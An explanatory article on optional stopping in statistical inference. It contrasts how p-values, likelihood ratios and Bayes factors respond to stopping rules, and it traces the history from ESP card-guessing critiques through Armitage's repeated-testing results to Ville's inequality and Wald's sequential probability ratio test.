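# Optional stopping and whether the reason for stopping an experiment should change its evidential value

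## What a stopping rule is and what is in dispute

A stopping rule determines when an experiment stops collecting data. Some rules set the number of observations beforehand. Others depend on the results, and deciding whether to stop or continue after looking at the data so far is called optional stopping. (Deciding whether to run a further experiment after seeing the results of earlier ones is a separate matter, called optional continuation.) For more than eighty years, statisticians and philosophers of science have argued over whether the stopping rule should affect how strongly the data count for or against a hypothesis. Given the same data, ordinary significance tests give different answers under different stopping rules, while most Bayesian methods give the same answer. The disagreement persists even when both sides accept the same data, model and arithmetic.

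### Twelve flies, two plans

Two biologists want to know whether white-eyed and red-eyed fruit flies are equally common in a population. Each repeatedly catches a fly, notes its eye colour and lets it go, and each records 9 white-eyed flies and 3 red-eyed ones. The first had planned to look at exactly 12 flies, while the second had planned to stop at the third red-eyed fly, which happened to turn up on the twelfth catch. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, put this pair of experiments together from older examples, and Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, work through the same numbers with ones and zeroes instead of flies.

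The parameter θ is the unknown proportion of white-eyed flies. The null hypothesis, the hypothesis under test, is that θ = 1/2. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. "Extreme" here means many white-eyed flies. A small p-value means that the data fit the null hypothesis badly.

For the first biologist, the possible results are the 4,096 sequences of 12 flies, all equally likely if θ = 1/2. Of these, 220 contain nine white-eyed flies, 66 contain ten, 12 contain eleven, and one contains twelve. That makes 299 sequences with nine or more, so the p-value is 299/4096, or about 0.073.

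The second biologist's experiment had no upper limit. Its result is the number of white-eyed flies caught before the third red-eyed one, and that number is nine or more exactly when the first 11 flies include at most two red-eyed ones. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of 11 flies, one has no red eyes, 11 have one red-eyed fly and 55 have two. The p-value is therefore 67/2048, or about 0.033. (Berger and Wolpert print 0.0338, a small slip.)

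Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. By that convention, the second biologist rejects the hypothesis of equal proportions and the first does not, although both are analyzing the same twelve flies.

The threshold is meant to limit the type I error rate, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Both biologists keep it under 5 percent. The first would reject only with ten or more white-eyed flies, which happens 1.9 percent of the time if θ = 1/2, and the second with nine or more, which happens 3.3 percent of the time. Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is a type II error, and a test's power is its probability of avoiding that error. If the true proportion is 3/4, the first biologist's test has a power of about 39 percent and the second's about 46 percent.

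Fletcher points out that all parties agree the stopping rule matters when designing an experiment, because it affects cost and the chances of learning something. They disagree about what to conclude once the twelve flies have been recorded.

### The same flies by likelihood

The difference between the biologists disappears if we compare the hypotheses by likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of θ. Any particular order of 9 white-eyed and 3 red-eyed flies has probability θ⁹(1−θ)³. The first plan allows 220 such orders, and the second allows only 55 because the last fly has to be red-eyed. The likelihoods are therefore 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³ and 55 θ⁹(1−θ)³, which have the same shape and differ only in height.

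The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The calculation for θ = 3/4 against θ = 1/2 follows.

| | Stop at 12 flies | Stop at the third red-eyed fly |
|---|---|---|
| p-value for θ = 1/2 | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| Probability of the data if θ = 3/4 | 0.2581 | 0.0645 |
| Probability of the data if θ = 1/2 | 0.0537 | 0.0134 |
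| Likelihood ratio, 3/4 against 1/2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The 220 cancels in one column and the 55 in the other, leaving a ratio of 19683/4096 in both. The data are therefore about 4.8 times as probable if three in four flies have white eyes as if half do.

Both hypotheses in that comparison are simple, meaning that each fixes one probability distribution for the data. The hypothesis that the proportions are unequal is composite. It allows many values of θ, and the probability of the data depends on θ, so there is no single number to put into the ratio. Bayesians get one by averaging these probabilities, weighted by a prior. A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses or parameter values before the data come in, and Bayes' theorem uses the data to update it to a posterior. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's average probabilities under two hypotheses, with each average weighted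 by a prior. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

With two simple hypotheses, the Bayes factor is just the likelihood ratio, with no averaging over values of θ. Someone who began by finding 3/4 and 1/2 equally credible ends with odds of 4.8 to 1 for 3/4, a posterior probability of about 0.83. Someone who began ten times more confident in 1/2 still favours it, by about two to one. If the rival to 1/2 is "anything from 0 to 1, all values equally credible", the Bayes factor drops to about 1.4 for both biologists, because the average includes many values of θ that fit the fly data very badly.

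### Why the stopping rule cancels

None of this is peculiar to flies. Suppose that after each catch the experimenter continues with some probability, which may depend in any way at all on the flies so far. Call it p₁ after the first fly, p₂ after the second, and so on. Write f(x₁|θ) for the probability that the first fly has the colour it has, f(x₂|θ) for the second, and so on. To get a given sequence of n flies and then stop, the experimenter has to see the first fly, continue, see the second, continue, and finally stop after the last:

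f(x₁|θ) × p₁ × f(x₂|θ) × p₂ × … × f(xₙ|θ) × (1 − pₙ)

The lecture notes in University of Bath's *Principles for Statistical Inference* then do the one thing needed, which is to reorder the factors:

[p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ₋₁ × (1 − pₙ)] × [f(x₁|θ) × f(x₂|θ) × … × f(xₙ|θ)]

The first bracket is the stopping part and the second is the data part. Only the data part contains θ, so the stopping part is the same in the numerator and denominator of a likelihood ratio and cancels.

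For the first biologist, the stopping part is 1 because the plan required continuing after each of the first eleven flies and stopping after the twelfth. It is also 1 for the second biologist, given a sequence in which the third red-eyed fly comes last. A third experimenter might roll a die after every catch and stop on a six. The stopping part for twelve flies is then (5/6)¹¹ × 1/6, or about 0.02, and it also cancels. The stopping part cancels even for an experimenter who deliberately stops as soon as the results look good, because that decision depends only on flies already caught.

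Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, prove the matching result for posterior odds. The full sequence of observations already determines that a deterministic rule would stop there, so conditioning on the stop as well changes nothing. The proof assumes that the prior does not depend on the rule, but some Bayesians choose priors that do. Berger and Wolpert note that the formulas recommended by Harold Jeffreys, an early advocate of Bayesian testing, give the first and second biologists' plans different priors. For the fly data, those priors lead to posterior means for θ of about 0.73 and 0.76, respectively.

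The stopping part does not cancel out of a p-value, because a p-value adds up the probabilities of results that did not occur along with the one that did. The stopping part is a constant for the recorded sequence, but it takes other values for other sequences. For example, nine white-eyed flies followed by three red-eyed ones is possible under both plans, but three red-eyed flies followed by nine white-eyed ones is possible only under the first, because the second would have ended after three catches. The stopping rule determines which unobserved results go into the sum, so changing the rule changes the p-value.

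### When the rule cannot be ignored

The cancellation works only if the probabilities of continuing do not depend on θ. A stopping rule is noninformative if we learn nothing from it about the hypothesis beyond what we learn from the data. Fletcher, following earlier work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, gives three conditions for this. The stopping part must not contain θ. Any unknown quantities that govern stopping must be free to take any value, regardless of the value of θ. If θ and those quantities have probabilities, they must be independent. The last condition rules out indirect information about θ. For example, if a laboratory tends to use a particular rule when it privately doubts a hypothesis, an outsider who learns of the rule also learns something about those doubts.

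A stopping rule can be "noninformative" even when the sample size carries information about θ. The second biologist would need to catch six flies on average to get the third red-eyed one if white and red eyes were equally common, and twelve if θ were 3/4. The length of the experiment is therefore a clue to θ, but anyone holding the list of flies already has that clue, so the rule adds nothing. Berger and Wolpert blame much of the disagreement over how common informative rules are on people confusing a sample size that carries information with a rule that carries extra information.

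Their own example of an informative rule is one that all sides can accept. Each observation is a success or a failure, and the probability of success is either 0.49 or 0.51. Observations arrive at an average rate of one a second if the probability is 0.49, and one an hour if it is 0.51. The experimenter stops at the first observation to arrive after a minute has passed. Suppose there are 60 observations. The successes and failures alone could not favour one value over the other by more than about 11 to 1. But the number of observations settles the question, because 59 arrivals within a minute are ordinary at one a second and practically impossible at one an hour. An analyst who ignored the stopping rule would throw away nearly all the evidence.

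Recording the arrival times and treating them as data makes the rule noninformative again, because the decision to stop then depends only on what is in the record. Berger and Wolpert think informative rules are rare in practice once the record includes everything the experimenter observed. That seems right for a laboratory that keeps good notes, but less obviously right for a reader who has only the published summary.

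### The stopping rule principle

The disputed claim, called the stopping rule principle, is that the same data provide the same evidence whichever noninformative stopping rule the experimenter used. It follows from the likelihood principle, the broader claim that results with proportional likelihood functions provide the same evidence about the parameter.

The Bath notes illustrate the reach of the stopping rule principle with an example from the statistician Debabrata Basu. A coin lands tails, heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads. The person tossing it might have planned to stop after ten tosses, after six heads, after three heads in a row, or once heads led tails by two. All four plans end at the tenth toss. Under the stopping rule principle, the evidence about the coin is the same in all four cases, and an analyst may proceed as if the plan had been ten tosses.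 To calculate a p-value, however, the analyst has to know which plan was used. Under the third plan, it is not clear which other sequences should count as more extreme than this one.

The principle rules out treating two results differently when the stopping rule is the only difference between them, but it does not define evidence or specify how to measure it. If the principle is false, then, as Fletcher observes, repeating an experiment exactly requires knowing how the original would have ended if the data had been different, which few published papers report in full.

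*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) sorts the main views of statistical evidence into three traditions, which split two to one over the stopping rule principle.

Likelihoodists measure evidence with likelihood ratios, without prior probabilities, and for them evidence is always a comparison of one hypothesis with another. They accept the principle because the stopping part cancels from every ratio they use.

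Bayesians measure evidence by how far the data shift the probabilities of hypotheses, usually with a Bayes factor. They accept the principle too, as long as the prior does not depend on the stopping rule.

Error statisticians are frequentists, who treat probability as long-run frequency. They hold that evidence depends on how often the method would mislead, and they reject the principle because changing the stopping rule can change how often that happens. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a post on the blog Error Statistics, says such a change can make "real alterations to the probative capacity of the test".

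### Two properties that are easy to confuse

People on both sides say that a method can or cannot "handle" optional stopping. The phrase can refer to at least two properties, and a method can have either without the other.

A statistical method is invariant to the stopping rule if the number it reports depends on the observed data and not on the rule that ended the experiment. The likelihood ratio of 4.8 is invariant in this sense. A separate property is an error guarantee that holds under every stopping rule. Hendriksen and colleagues state this guarantee for a test with a 5 percent limit: if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the test ever rejects it, at any sample size, must be at most 5 percent. A method with such a guarantee at every data-dependent stopping time, planned or not, is called anytime-valid.

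A correctly computed p-value has neither property. If the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.05 or less turns up at most 5 percent of the time, but this guarantee holds only under the stopping rule used in the calculation. The second biologist's 0.033 is correct only for someone who planned to stop at the third red-eyed fly.

It is easy to make a p-value invariant. Compute it every time as if the sample size had been fixed in advance, and nine white-eyed flies out of twelve give 0.073 no matter who caught them or why they stopped. What goes missing is the guarantee. Imagine a biologist who computes this fixed-sample p-value after every fly, stops and announces a finding as soon as it reaches 0.05 or less, and gives up after twelve flies. If θ = 1/2, there are three ways to end up announcing something false:

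- The first five flies all have white eyes, with probability 1/32.
- Failing that, seven of the first eight do, with probability 5/256.
- Failing that too, nine of the first eleven do, with probability 25/2048.

These add up to 129/2048, or 6.3 percent. That is over the 5 percent limit and more than three times the 1.9 percent for a biologist who looks only once, after twelve flies. A longer experiment with more looks can only raise the figure. Some rules do keep the rate under the limit. If the biologist plans to stop at the third red-eyed fly, the fixed-sample p-value reaches 0.05 or less only 1.9 percent of the time when θ = 1/2. But a reader who does not know which rule the experimenter followed cannot rely on the limit.

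Suppose the impatient biologist stops at the eleventh fly with nine white-eyed ones. The fixed-sample p-value is 0.033, but an error statistician considers that number irrelevant here. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), another post on the same blog, defines the actual significance level as the probability of having reached a nominally significant result at any look up to the one where the experiment stopped, which in this case is 0.063. A colleague who had planned on eleven flies and caught the same ones could report 0.033 and reject the null hypothesis. A likelihoodist reports a ratio of 9.6 for θ = 3/4 against θ = 1/2 in both cases and considers the biologists' plans irrelevant.

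A measure of evidence can be unaffected by the stopping rule and still not guarantee valid error rates. Chugg and colleagues compare measures under optional stopping by whether each keeps a clear meaning and whether it also yields valid error rates. The likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses meets both criteria. A Bayes factor whose priors are fixed in advance keeps its meaning, but it generally does not limit the type I error rate when the null hypothesis is composite, because what holds on average over the prior may fail for particular parameter values. E-processes, a more recent kind of statistic, are constructed to guarantee valid error rates at every stopping time.

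The statistician D. R. Cox pointed out in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) that the Bayesian argument gets its independence of the sampling rule "by answering a somewhat different question" from the one statisticians usually had in mind. The Bayesian question is how credible θ = 1/2 is, given these flies and what one believed before. The usual question is how often this way of catching flies and announcing results would lead to a false announcement. The stopping rule matters only to the second question, and Cox's remark leaves open which one a measure of evidence should answer.

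## Sampling until the result is significant, 1940 to 1969

The biologist who computed a p-value after every fly, and planned to stop after at most twelve flies, had a type I error rate of 6.3 percent. An experimenter who sets no limit and keeps sampling until the result is significant can raise the rate to 100 percent. Statisticians worked this out in the 1940s and 1950s, and they first looked for the problem in research on extrasensory perception.

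### Card guessing

In a typical card-guessing experiment, a subject repeatedly guessed which of five symbols was on a hidden card. Luck alone would give one hit in five, or about 200 in a thousand guesses, with a standard deviation of about 12.6. A total of 225 would be significant at the 5 percent level. In 1940 the probabilist William Feller published a critique of this research, *Statistical Aspects of ESP*, in the *Journal of Parapsychology*. He suggested, among other things, that some of the impressive totals might come from ending a series of guesses when the score was favourable.

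In a guessing experiment, a subject's score drifts above and below the chance level, and the investigator has to stop somewhere. If investigators tend to stop when the score is high and continue when it is low, they will publish too many high totals, even if they record every guess honestly. The statistician I. J. Good, who pressed this point on colleagues from 1950 onwards, compared such an experimenter to a gambler who leaves the table while ahead, pretending to have a plane to catch. *Who is allowed to cheat* quotes the comparison.

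Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined an unscrupulous experimenter who wants an unwary statistician to reject a true null hypothesis. The statistician applies an ordinary fixed-sample test, but the experimenter keeps sampling until the test rejects. Robbins showed mathematically that the experimenter is certain to succeed, however strict the test. He added that this can happen without any intent to deceive, since the experimenter and statistician are "often the same person". The practice became known as "sampling to reach a foregone conclusion", a phrase from 1954 that Doing Bayesian Data Analysis' *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013) credits to the statistician Francis Anscombe.

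### Why the result always becomes significant

Suppose that each observation comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that the null hypothesis, a mean of 0, is true. The sum of the first n observations, Sₙ, has a standard deviation of √n, so the standardised mean, Zₙ = Sₙ/√n, has a standard deviation of 1 at every sample size. The usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects the null hypothesis when Zₙ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

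At any single sample size, this happens 5 percent of the time. The ordinary average, Sₙ/n, approaches zero as the data accumulate, but Zₙ does not converge. The test multiplies the average by √n, which exactly offsets the shrinkage, so Zₙ is as variable after a million observations as after one.

It is fairly easy to see why a wandering Zₙ must eventually leave the range from −1.96 to 1.96:

1. The values of Zₙ at two sample sizes are correlated because the larger sample contains the smaller one. The correlation is the square root of the ratio of the sample sizes, so between 100 and 10,000 observations it is only 0.1.
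2. The values at 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on are therefore close to being independent draws, and each has a 5 percent chance of falling outside the range.
3. An experimenter with no limit on the sample size gets an endless supply of these nearly fresh chances. The probability of missing on all of them is zero.

Robbins relied on a sharper result, the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the wandering goes. For the observations above, it reads:

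lim sup (as n → ∞) of Sₙ / √(2n ln ln n) = 1, with probability 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln ln n means ln(ln n). The "lim sup" is the largest value that the ratio keeps getting arbitrarily close to as n grows. The sum will exceed 0.99√(2n ln ln n) infinitely often, but will exceed 1.01√(2n ln ln n) only finitely many times.

Dividing by √n gives the corresponding result for the test statistic Zₙ. It comes close to √(2 ln ln n) infinitely often, which grows without limit, though very slowly. Zₙ therefore exceeds 1.96, 3, 10 or any other fixed threshold infinitely often. By symmetry, it also falls below the negative of any such threshold infinitely often.

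None of this requires normally distributed data. Erdős (1942), in *On the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*, credits Aleksandr Khinchin and Andrei Kolmogorov with the law for the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, which behave like tosses of a fair coin. The law also holds for independent card guesses, once we subtract the expected number of hits and scale by the standard deviation.

### How long the wait can be

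Crossing the threshold is certain only if sampling can continue forever, so "with probability 1" is less alarming than it sounds for an experimenter who has to stop at some point. Robbins's example was a one-sided test that rejects when Zₙ exceeds 3.09, which has a type I error rate of 0.1 percent at a fixed sample size. The quantity √(2 ln ln n) is about 1.75 at a hundred observations, 2.29 at a million and 2.46 at a billion, and it does not reach 3.09 until n is around 10⁵¹. A lucky experimenter may cross much sooner, because the law describes only the long run.

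Even at the 5 percent level, the average number of observations needed to reach significance is infinite. If it were a finite number N, the average squared sum at the moment of stopping would also be N, because each observation adds 1 to the variance of the sum. But the experimenter stops only when the sum is at least 1.96√n in size, where n is the number of observations so far. The squared sum is then at least 3.84n, so its average is at least 3.84N, which contradicts the assumption that N is finite. Everyone who persists reaches significance eventually, but a few take long enough to make the average infinite.

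### The cost of a few looks

A working scientist would want to know how much 5 or 50 looks at the data can raise the chance of a false positive, but the dispute went on for almost thirty years with very little information of that kind. In 1969, the medical statistician Peter Armitage and his colleagues Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe set out to supply it in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. They considered binomial, normal and exponential observations, testing after each one at the same nominal level and stopping at the first significant result.

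Suppose an experimenter looks at normal data with a known standard deviation after each equal batch of new observations, and applies the two-sided 5 percent test at each look. The chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis at one or more looks is as follows.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 50 | 32.0% |
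| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

The two-look case shows where the extra error comes from. Among 1,000 experiments in which the null hypothesis is true, about 50 are significant halfway, and about 50 would be significant at the end if every experiment ran to completion. Only about 17 are significant at both looks, which leaves 33 that are significant only halfway and 33 that are significant only at the end. An experimenter who looks only at the end makes about 50 false announcements, while one who also looks halfway, and stops if the result is significant, makes about 83. The extra 33 come from experiments that would no longer have been significant if they had continued to the end.

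Suppose the first half of the data gives a Z of 2.1 and the second half alone gives 0.3. The combined value is (2.1 + 0.3)/√2, or about 1.7, which is not significant, but an experimenter who stopped halfway would never learn this.

If the two looks used entirely separate data, the error rate would be 9.75 percent. The actual rate is lower because the final analysis includes the first half of the data, which makes the two results tend to agree. The same overlap explains why the figures in the table rise quickly at first and then more slowly. Going from 100 looks to 1,000 adds 900 tests, but only about a quarter of the experimenters who had no significant result after 100 looks get one in those tests. At roughly that rate for each further tenfold increase, about one in five of all experimenters would still have no significant result after a million observations.

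Later work agrees with these numbers. McPherson returned to the subject in 1974 and found that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5 percent error rate to nearly 20 percent, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He also found that a threshold of 1.07 percent at each look would bring the overall error rate back to 5 percent. The corrected designs now used in clinical trials are based on the same idea. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study with 100 looks and got false positives 37.6 percent of the time.

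The rates are somewhat lower for coin tosses. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeated the binomial part of the 1969 calculations by simulating 10,000 runs for each setting, with a test after every toss of a fair coin. About 17 percent of the runs had produced a significant result by around the 50th toss, 23 percent by the 100th and 26 percent by the 150th. The rates are lower because a count of heads can take only whole-number values. Even five heads in a row are not significant in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, so the first five tests cannot produce a false positive, and many later ones have less than the nominal 5 percent chance of producing one.

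### Two morals

By the end of the 1950s, everyone in the dispute agreed that a persistent experimenter can nominally reject any true null hypothesis at any significance level. The American statistician L. J. Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian methods, accepted this in a 1959 lecture printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, but he disagreed with what others concluded from it. Most writers, including Feller, Robbins and Anscombe by Savage's account, took it to mean that such an experimenter's data are worthless or at least need special interpretation.

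Robbins proposed restricting when the experimenter could stop. The simplest safeguard is to fix the sample size in advance, but he thought this often too rigid for practical use, so he proposed a minimum and a maximum instead and gave an upper limit for the resulting error rate. An experimenter who crossed the threshold somewhere in the permitted range would, if forced to continue to the maximum, still have a fair chance of being above it there. Since results above the threshold at the maximum are rare, crossings anywhere in the range cannot be very common. For a one-sided test with a threshold of 3.09 and a maximum twice the minimum, the chance of still being above the threshold is at least 10 percent, so the type I error rate is at most ten times the nominal 0.1 percent, or 1 percent. As the permitted range widens, the limit rises towards 100 percent and becomes useless. Robbins ended by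 asking for methods of analysis that would be relatively insensitive to optional stopping.

At the same 1959 meeting, the British statistician George Barnard suggested that the test should measure how long an experiment took to reach significance, rather than its final success rate. He gave the example of a researcher who tries to demonstrate extrasensory perception by continuing until the result reaches a significance level of one in ten thousand. Barnard argued that the final success rate is a poor guide because the researcher was always going to stop at an impressive one. If the experiment took a very long time, the evidence for extrasensory perception is very weak. By this method, someone who tests at the 5 percent level after every observation and first gets a significant result on the 100th should report a p-value of 0.374, as the table above shows. Armitage also argued that the reason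 for stopping matters. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* records his mock-biblical warning about a man who stopped because the data had moved far enough from his hypothesis: "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

Savage drew the opposite conclusion. In his example, an experimenter stops after seeing 6 red-eyed flies in 100, feeling that this is enough to overthrow a popular theory that about 1 percent of the flies have red eyes. Savage argued that the experimenter's intention to persist does not change what the data show. He considered the significance level a poor measure of evidence if it changes with that intention, or if a determined person can obtain any level at will. He relied on the likelihood instead. The data are about 350 times as probable if 6 percent of the flies have red eyes as if 1 percent do, whatever made the experimenter stop.

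The normal example partly supports him. In experiments that all end with Zₙ at 1.96, and so with a fixed-sample p-value of 0.05, the likelihood ratio between a mean of 0.2 and a mean of 0 depends on the number of observations. With 100 observations, it is 6.8 to 1 in favour of 0.2. With 400, it is close to even. With 900, it is about 500 to 1 in favour of 0, because the sample mean is now only 0.065. An experimenter who needed 900 observations to reach significance has therefore produced strong evidence against a mean of 0.2, even though the p-value is still 0.05.

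The result depends, however, on which rival mean is compared with 0. The sample mean fits the data best, and when Zₙ is 1.96 its likelihood is 6.8 times that of a mean of 0, at every sample size. If experimenters can choose the rival after seeing the data, they can be certain of obtaining any likelihood ratio against a true null hypothesis by sampling until Zₙ is large enough.

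## Likelihood ratios that can be watched continuously, 1939 to 1970

But if the experimenter has to name the rival hypothesis before seeing the data, the likelihood ratio tends towards zero when the null hypothesis is true. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the sampling goes on.

### A likelihood ratio is a fair bet

Suppose a coin is either fair (the null hypothesis) or lands heads three times in four (the alternative). Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio for the alternative by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.

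The same thing happens with any two simple hypotheses. Write f₀(x) for the probability of result x under the null hypothesis and f₁(x) for its probability under the rival. To find the average ratio when the null hypothesis is true, we weight each possible ratio by f₀(x) and add up:

Σ f₀(x) × f₁(x)/f₀(x) = Σ f₁(x) = 1

The f₀(x) cancels and leaves the rival's probabilities, which have to add up to 1.

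Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, interpret this result in terms of gambling. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before every toss, puts three quarters of their current money on heads and the rest on tails. The bets are at even odds, so the winning stake doubles and the losing stake is lost. A head therefore multiplies the bettor's money by 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 and a tail multiplies it by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the bettor's wealth always equals the likelihood ratio. Nine heads and three tails leave the bettor with 4.8 units, the likelihood ratio for the nine white-eyed and three red-eyed flies.

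If the coin is fair, the odds are fair too, so the bettor will have, on average, the same amount after the next toss as now. A process with this property is a martingale, and a test martingale is one that starts at 1 and never becomes negative.

A fair game can ruin nearly everyone who plays it. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply the bettor's wealth by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, one unit has shrunk to about 0.0000006. The average over all bettors is still 1 because a very few lucky ones hold almost all the money. Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, credits the probabilist J. L. Doob with the general result that, for independent observations from the same distribution, the likelihood ratio goes to zero with probability 1 when the null hypothesis is true, unless the two hypotheses are the same.

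### Ville's inequality

The French mathematician Jean Ville brought martingales into probability theory in the 1930s, for reasons that had little to do with experiments. Richard von Mises had proposed that a sequence of heads and tails is random if the proportion of heads approaches a limit and no rule for selecting tosses based on earlier ones can change that limit. As Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009) recount in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, Ville found this definition too weak. Some sequences pass von Mises's tests even though their proportion of heads approaches 1/2 while never falling below it, which the law of the iterated logarithm rules out for a fair coin. Ville replaced the selection rules with betting strategies. Under his definition, a sequence is random if a given strategy, starting with one unit and never risking more than it has, does not make unlimited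 money from it. William Feller, who later criticized card-guessing experiments, reviewed Ville's first note on this in two sentences and apparently couldn't see the point of it.

Ville showed in his 1939 book that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that a test martingale ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

To prove this, suppose α is 0.05 and the bettor stops on first reaching at least 20 units. Stopping is the same as betting nothing from then on, so the game stays fair and the bettor's average wealth after n tosses is still 1. Let q be the probability that the bettor has reached 20 by then. In those cases the bettor holds at least 20 units, and in all others at least zero, so the average is at least 20q. Since the average is 1, q is at most 1/20. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching 20.

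The bound is a little loose because the bettor usually jumps past 20. Ramdas (2018), in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, accounts for this overshoot, and for a ratio that otherwise goes to zero, the exact probability is 1 divided by the average wealth at the moment of crossing. With our coin, the last head multiplies a wealth below 20 by 1.5, so the bettor crosses with between 20 and 30 units. The chance of ever crossing with a fair coin is therefore between 1/30 and 1/20. Adding up the probabilities of the sequences that cross gives about 4.1 percent.

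Persistence works with a p-value because an experimenter who waits for Zₙ to pass 1.96 gets endless, nearly fresh chances, and a bad start makes no difference in the long run. It doesn't work with a likelihood ratio because a bettor has to make up earlier losses. If the ratio has fallen to 0.05, the bettor must multiply what remains by 400 to reach 20, and the chance of ever doing so is at most 1 in 400.

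We can also see the difference on the scale of Zₙ. When normal observations with standard deviation 1 are used to test a mean of 0 against a mean of 0.2, the likelihood ratio reaches 20 only if Zₙ is at least 2.5 at 100 observations, 3.5 at 900 and 10.1 at 10,000. This required value eventually grows in proportion to √n, much faster than the fluctuations in Zₙ when the true mean is 0. By the law of the iterated logarithm, those fluctuations reach only about √(2 ln ln n), which is 2.1 at 10,000 observations.

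A likelihood ratio against a rival named in advance is therefore both invariant to the stopping rule and anytime-valid. The invariance isn't what provides the guarantee, though, because the ratio for whichever mean fits best is invariant too and has no such guarantee. (Savage's 1959 example of an urn, in his defence of Bayesian methods, turns on the same kind of bound.)

### Wald's two boundaries

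Abraham Wald had attended the same mathematical seminar in Vienna as Ville, but he began watching likelihood ratios to solve a practical problem. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain complained that ordnance trials of a fixed size were wasteful, since an experienced officer could often tell after a few hundred rounds how the trial would end. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman struggled with the problem, then took it to Wald. Industrial inspectors already took a second sample when the first was inconclusive, a practice that the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* traces to work by Dodge and Romig in 1929. Wald's method allowed a decision after every observation. It first circulated in a restricted report in 1943, and he published it as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

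The sequential probability ratio test uses an upper boundary B, above 1, and a lower boundary A, below 1. After each observation, the experimenter updates the likelihood ratio. They reject the null hypothesis if the ratio is at least B, accept it if the ratio is at most A, and otherwise take another observation.

To choose the boundaries, start from the error rates we want: α for rejecting a true null hypothesis and β for accepting a false one. Every sequence that ends at the upper boundary is at least B times as probable under the rival as under the null hypothesis. Adding up all these sequences, the probability of rejection under the rival, 1 − β, must be at least B times α. So B can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same argument at the lower boundary shows that A must be at least β/(1 − α). Wald ignored the overshoot and used these limits as the boundaries:

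B ≈ (1 − β)/α  and  A ≈ β/(1 − α)

If both target error rates are 5 percent, B is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and A is 1/19, or about 0.053. Because these values are approximate, they guarantee only that each error rate is at most 1/19, or about 5.3 percent. An experimenter who wants a guaranteed limit of 5 percent can use 20 and 1/20 instead, and Ville's inequality then bounds both error rates.

If the first eight tosses are heads, the ratio reaches 25.6, and the experimenter stops and rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If the first five are tails, the ratio falls to 0.031, and the experimenter stops and accepts the hypothesis. A less extreme run might go heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, and then six more heads. The ratio after each toss is 1.5, 2.25, 1.1, 1.7, 2.5, 3.8, 1.9, 2.8, 4.3, 6.4, 9.6, 14.4 and 21.6, so the experimenter stops after the thirteenth toss and rejects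 the hypothesis.

### How many observations the test saves

The average length of the test follows from Wald's equation, which sets the average of a sum at the moment of stopping equal to the average number of terms multiplied by the average size of one term. Here the sum is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the coin is fair, each toss changes the sum by −0.144 on average. The sum ends near −ln 19, or −2.94, about 95 percent of the time and near +2.94 about 5 percent of the time, for an average of −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by −0.144 gives about 18 tosses. If heads has probability 0.75, the same calculation gives about 20. The true averages are a few tosses higher because of the overshoot.

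A test with a fixed sample size needs 42 tosses to keep both error rates at or below 5 percent, rejecting the null hypothesis if at least 27 are heads. Wald's test takes roughly half as many tosses on average, even though the experimenter checks the results after each one.

The saving is similar when the hypotheses are harder to tell apart. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, tested a fair coin against one with a 0.6 probability of heads, again with 5 percent error rates. The fixed-sample test needed 280 tosses. In 10,000 simulated runs for each setting, a version of Wald's test with boundaries at 20 and 1/20 took an average of 138 tosses if the coin was fair and 139 if the probability was 0.6. They also point out that the fixed-sample test rejects the fair coin at 154 heads out of 280, even though the likelihood ratio there is about 0.96, which means the data are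 slightly more probable if the coin is fair. Wald's test can't do this, because it rejects only when the data favour the rival by a wide margin.

Wald conjectured that his test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests whose two error rates are no higher, and Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Rather surprisingly, this holds whether the null hypothesis or the rival is true.

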